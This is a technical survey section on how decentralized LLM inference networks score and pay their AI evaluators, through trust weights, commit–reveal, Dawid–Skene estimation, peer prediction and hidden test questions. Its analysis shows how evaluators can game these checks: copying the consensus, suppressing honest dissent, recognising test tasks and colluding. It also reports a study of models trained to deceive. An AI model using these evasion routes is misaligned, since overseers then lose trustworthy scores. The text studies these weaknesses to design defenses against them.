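A network can measure its evaluators' errors directly by giving them some tasks with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each evaluator's accuracy and find the mistakes that evaluators share. They also recommend choosing the voting method with these examples before applying it to new data, because the best method depends on the pattern of errors. With nine evaluators, for example, the median limits the effect of a mistake shared by four but reproduces one shared by seven.

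DecentLLMs already keeps some of the data this would require. It records every answer and score on its ledger, and Jo and Park suggest using these records to reorganise the groups of generators and evaluators. But without known correct answers, the records show only which evaluators disagree with the others, and an evaluator that disagrees may be right.

The January study also proposes occasional tasks of this kind, and *PoQ-Judge* simulated them. In 5% of rounds, the network received a quality score based on a reference answer and used it to adjust the weight of each part of the combined score. These automatic adjustments reproduced most of what the earlier study had found by hand. The weight of similarity to the reference rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while the weights of the two misleading parts, fit with the question and agreement between evaluators, fell to 0.37 and 0.25 times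 theirs.

This doesn't show that the method would work on live requests. The part that gained the most weight needs a reference answer, and outside a simulation the other 95% of rounds don't have one. The trained evaluator's weight fell to 0.601, exactly the same as the weights of two unrelated parts, which suggests that all three may have been contributing placeholder scores. According to the paper, the trained evaluator returned a default score in another test. The reported outcome is the average payment to generators, which fell slightly and doesn't show whether the new weights picked better answers.

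Testing evaluators on tasks with known answers has practical limits too. With 100 test tasks, the estimated accuracy of an evaluator that is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Someone has to write the tasks and keep the answers secret, so the network has to place some trust in that party, which it was meant to avoid. The tasks also have to look like ordinary requests, because a hostile evaluator that recognises them can score them honestly and lie only about the answers it wants to influence.

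## Paying and weighting evaluators by their agreement

Evaluating answers takes computing time, so an open network has to pay evaluators. If every score earned the same amount, an evaluator could get paid for submitting random numbers. Networks therefore tie payment to how good the scores seem to be, and some also give more influence to evaluators with better records.

Accurate records of how often each voter is right can help a lot. *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain* (2019) gives an example with five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, the group approves the correct one only 56% of the time. A simple majority would be right 88% of the time, which is worse than either good voter alone. When voters err independently, the best weight for a voter with accuracy *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In this example, each good voter then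 gets over five times the weight of a weak one, and the group is right 93% of the time.

*p* is hard to determine because nobody knows which answer is right on a live request. Most schemes therefore compare each evaluator's verdict with the group's.

### Payment for closeness

Proof of Quality has worked this way since Tian and colleagues added running costs to it in 2025. If an evaluator gives an answer the score *s* out of 10 and the combined score is *c*, its distance from the consensus is

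*d* = |*s* − *c*| / 10,

and it earns

α(1 − *d*) − β*C*,

where *C* is its running cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and α and β set how much closeness and cost matter. Fortytwo's reputation scheme also rewards agreement with the network's own ranking, and Lui and Sun describe a similar penalty for deviation in Bittensor.

These payments are barely higher for good evaluators than for mediocre ones. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, the best evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with answer quality, and it earned 0.910 per round. The MiniLM cross-encoder earned 0.890 with a correlation of only 0.39. The DeBERTa model that scored answers backwards earned much less, 0.496, but mostly because it was slow. Its average distance from the consensus was 0.213, compared with 0.090 for the best evaluator, and that gap accounts for only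 about 0.12 of the 0.41 difference in pay.

### Trust weights that almost always rise

The same study gives each evaluator a trust weight *w*, which determines how much its score counts in a weighted mean. After each round, the network multiplies the weight by

1 + λ(0.5 − *d*),

where λ sets the speed of change, and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. An evaluator gains trust whenever it is within half the scale of the consensus.

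The five evaluators' average distances ranged from 0.087 to 0.213, low enough that even the backwards evaluator's weight tends to rise. The study doesn't report λ or the maximum weight. If λ were 0.01 and the maximum were twice the starting weight, an evaluator at a distance of 0.09 would reach the maximum after 170 rounds, and the backwards one after 242. Each evaluator took part in about 3,000 rounds. Once all the weights reach the maximum, they are equal, and the weighted mean is the same as the plain mean.

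A manipulator can gain trust too. Suppose two honest evaluators give an answer 8 and a manipulator gives it 1. If all three have equal weight, the consensus is 5.67. The manipulator's distance is 0.47, so its weight goes up, even though it lowered the answer's score by more than two points. Because its score pulls the mean towards it, the manipulator could differ from the other two by up to 7.5 points before losing any trust.

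In the attack simulation, trust weighting performed no better than the plain mean. The changes in generators' rewards under the two rules never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points. Tian and his co-authors attribute this to weights drifting up to the maximum and to a feedback loop in which the network measures evaluators against a consensus that their own weights helped set.

Replacing 0.5 with 0.15 in the formula is an easy fix for the drift. The backwards evaluator would then tend to lose weight, and the other four would tend to gain it. But if most of the evaluators had scored backwards, the same change could have penalised the accurate ones. In *PoQ-Judge*, Tian and colleagues still describe trust weights based on distance from the consensus.

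### Dissent costs money and copying saves it

Suppose an evaluator finds a mistake that would lower its score for an answer to 3, but expects the other two members of its committee to miss the mistake and give 8. If they do, an honest score puts it a third of the scale from the mean, while a score of 8 puts it exactly on the mean, so the payment rule rewards it for not reporting the mistake.

In Jo and Park's example, Qwen3-235B correctly marked down the wrong answer G8. But under Proof of Quality's formula, with the median as the consensus, Qwen3-235B would have earned less for closeness to the consensus than any other honest evaluator. Evaluators could also all earn the maximum for closeness without doing the work, by giving every answer a 7.

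Bittensor has had to deal with copying in practice. It publishes every evaluator's weights so that anyone can check the payments, as Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains, but this also lets anyone copy them. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, proves why copying is profitable. With the other evaluators' weights held fixed, an evaluator's income from one round rises as its weight for a generator approaches the consensus, and the network cuts off any weight above the consensus.

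The best strategy is therefore to submit the consensus, which is easier to calculate from published weights than to reach by honest evaluation. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, many large copiers did this and earned more per token staked than any single honest evaluator. If most evaluators copy, the few that still evaluate honestly effectively decide everyone's scores.

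### Secret commitments

The usual defence against copying, commit–reveal, uses hashes in the same way as the random draw of evaluators. Each evaluator publishes a hash of its scores and discloses the scores only after a deadline. The hash must also include a random number, because otherwise the same scores would always produce the same hash and a copier could recognise them.

Opentensor simulated the effect on less than two days of data from 30 subnets. It added a copier with 5% of the stake that always submitted the latest consensus it could see. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's earnings per token below those of the median evaluator. The delay needed ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours. In the other ten, no delay that Opentensor tested was enough.

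A copier that gave up could assign its tokens to an honest evaluator, which would keep 18% of the earnings as a fee. Copying is therefore worthwhile whenever it earns more than 82% of what the median evaluator earns. It did so in all 30 subnets, including the 20 where the delay worked. Longer delays also make new generators wait longer for recognition, and some may lose their place in the subnet before they get it.

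Old scores help a copier only if they are still roughly right. Bittensor acknowledges that hiding scores therefore doesn't work when the ranking of generators hardly changes.

In Opentensor's 2024 design, the network kept using an evaluator's old weights if the evaluator failed to disclose new ones. An evaluator could therefore wait for the others to disclose their weights and then choose whichever of its own two sets paid better. Bittensor now encrypts the weights and unlocks them automatically after a set time, so evaluators no longer have that choice.

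Secrecy cannot stop evaluators from agreeing on their scores beforehand, and it doesn't help an honest dissenter, who still earns less for being far from the consensus.

### Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating evaluators' accuracy without known answers. It starts with a guess at the correct verdicts, usually the majority vote, and estimates how often each evaluator makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the likely verdicts, giving more weight to evaluators that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

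A simple case shows why this can work. Three evaluators, A, B and C, judge whether answers are good or bad. Half of the answers are good, and A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%, whether the answer is good or bad. If their errors are independent, A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. For any two evaluators with accuracies *p* and *q*,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

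The three pairs therefore give 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives

(2*p* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64,

so A is right 90% of the time, or 10%. The agreement rates are the same if all three evaluators are always reversed, so they cannot settle which it is. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to LLM evaluators, chooses the version that fits the majority vote better. That would be the wrong one if most of the evaluators scored backwards.

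The method also assumes that evaluators' errors are independent given the correct verdict, but LLMs' errors often aren't. Hossain and colleagues found that the most accurate frontier models they tested made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent evaluators would, even when the models came from different developers. Evaluators that share mistakes agree more often, and the method counts that agreement as accuracy.

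### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, also compares evaluators with each other, but it pays them only for agreement beyond what they would reach without looking at the answers.

One version, which Opentensor suggests for tasks with no checkable truth, scores two evaluators by how often they agree about the same answer, minus how often their verdicts match on different answers. A and B agree on 74% of answers, and their verdicts on different answers would match 50% of the time by chance, so they earn 24 points. If both called every answer good, both rates would be 100% and they would earn nothing.

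The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward dissent. Each evaluator gives its own verdict and predicts what share of the others will give each verdict. A verdict earns more if it is more common than predicted. If 35% of evaluators call an answer bad when the average prediction was 20%, those evaluators earn more than the majority. The original guarantee of honest reporting requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs about how verdicts are distributed.

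Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a payment based on determinants. For each pair of evaluators, the network counts how often both said good, both said bad, or only one of them said good. The determinant is

(both good × both bad) − (only the first good × only the second good).

The network calculates the determinant for two separate batches of answers and multiplies the results. An evaluator's payment is the sum of these products over all its peers. In a batch of 100 answers, A and B would typically agree that 37 are good and 37 are bad, and each would rate 13 good that the other rates bad. The determinant is 37 × 37 − 13 × 13 = 1,200, so over two such batches each evaluator earns 1,200 × 1,200 = 1.44 million units from this pairing. An evaluator that always rates answers good, or guesses at random, has an expected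 determinant of zero with every peer.

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains that networks can estimate this measure without bias from a limited number of answers, which is impossible for the standard measure of shared information. Payments are still erratic when batches are small. They are non-negative only on average, although Chen and colleagues write that they can't be negative. With eight answers split into two batches of four, comparing A and B would cost them money about one time in eight. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that an evaluator can avoid such losses by always giving the same verdict. It would earn nothing, but a cautious owner might prefer that.

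An evaluator also earns nothing for knowledge that no peer shares. If only A can spot a certain kind of mistake, the others' verdicts will never confirm A's judgment.

### Tests with language models

Chen and colleagues had three models with about 7 billion parameters judge answers from a model of similar size. Over ten rounds, each evaluator adjusted its verdicts in whatever direction raised its payment, and a majority vote then decided. None of the models needed retraining. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

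| Benchmark | Best single evaluator beforehand | Best rival method with a majority vote | Peer prediction with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gain on MMLU is substantial, but the GPQA result is below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. Chen and colleagues included no hostile evaluators. They also didn't test a version that paid the same three evaluators for plain agreement, so the benefit may come from letting the evaluators influence one another rather than from the determinants.

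The paper's proof that honest evaluators earn the most assumes that the questions in a batch are similar, that each evaluator follows the same strategy on all of them, and that errors are independent given the truth. Its justification for the last assumption is that the models run separately, but such models can still have learned the same mistakes. As an exception to the result, an evaluator that reverses every verdict earns as much as an honest one.

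*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to free text, and scores the generators rather than the evaluators. A small evaluator model estimates how likely one generator's answer is, first without and then with another generator's answer as context. The second generator scores well if its answer makes the first generator's answer easier to predict, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide which answer is right.

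Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with a 135-million-parameter evaluator. Ordinary scoring by a 7-billion-parameter evaluator worked less well.

The method is much weaker at choosing individual answers. An honest generator outscored a deceptive copy of itself on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Average scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked better with small evaluators than with large ones, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to small models relying more on the answer they have just read.

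### Hidden questions with known answers

A network that hides test questions among its tasks can pay and weight evaluators by their results on those questions instead of their popularity. Opentensor notes that if tests make up a share *p* of all tasks, fines on the order of 1/*p* can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose one task in 20 is a test and an evaluator gains 10 tokens from each undetected lie. If it always lies, it gains 10 tokens on 95% of tasks, so the fine on the other 5% must exceed 190 tokens to make lying unprofitable.

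Fining every wrong verdict would also punish honest mistakes. Evaluator C, which is wrong 40% of the time, would lose an average of 3.8 tokens per task without cheating. A long record of test results is a fairer basis for weights. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) favours using a limited number of known answers to correct for every evaluator's errors over using them to pick the best few evaluators. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) shows that setting plausible limits on evaluators' error rates makes estimates steadier when known answers are scarce, but adds a small bias.

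Test results can also go out of date. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an evaluator's error rates depend on whose work it is reading, so error rates measured on one agent's work may not apply to another's. Tests built from weak generators' answers would overrate an evaluator that misses the subtler mistakes of strong generators. A test also becomes less useful after an evaluator is fined for failing it, because the evaluator then knows which question was the test and can tell others.

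### What happens when evaluators collude

Suppose B stops judging and copies C, the least accurate of the three evaluators:

| Measure | A, B and C judge independently | B copies C |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy, which hidden tests estimate | 90%, 80%, 60% | 90%, 60%, 60% |
| Average agreement with the other two | 66%, 65%, 57% | 58%, 79%, 79% |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 90%, 80%, 60% | 58%, 100%, 100% |
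| Determinant payment, in millions of units | 1.60, 1.53, 0.25 | 0.32, 6.41, 6.41 |

B does less work and becomes less accurate, but earns four times as much. The agreement-based estimate scores both copies as perfect and A as little better than chance.

B and C are a majority here, but Dawid and Skene's method can also fail against a colluding minority. Suppose three honest evaluators are each right 70% of the time, and two colluders answer each question with the same coin flip. Any two honest evaluators agree on only 58% of answers, while the colluders always agree. The best fit to these votes treats the colluders as always right and the honest evaluators as guessing, so a plain majority vote would have been safer.

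The theory behind peer prediction doesn't cover collusion. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) relies on a rule that two evaluators' verdicts cannot share more information than either contains about the task. The rule holds only if the evaluators are connected by nothing but the task, and colluders also share a plan. Qiu and colleagues likewise prove only that an agent gains nothing by deceiving on its own. In one of their tests with four generators, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half of the group. Results were better with a much smaller evaluator, and were mixed only when three of the four generators were deceptive. These generators answered separately, and a group that agreed on its answers beforehand might score higher.

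A bribe can also outweigh the payment for honesty. If B lies about one answer out of 200 to help an ally, its determinant payment falls by only about 4%. Lying selectively violates the assumption that evaluators use the same strategy on every question.

The limits on the median from earlier sections still hold under collusion, because they allow for any scores a minority might submit, coordinated or not. Hidden tests also still work, as long as the colluders can't recognise them. Commit–reveal still prevents colluders from copying an honest evaluator's fresh scores, but they can copy each other's.
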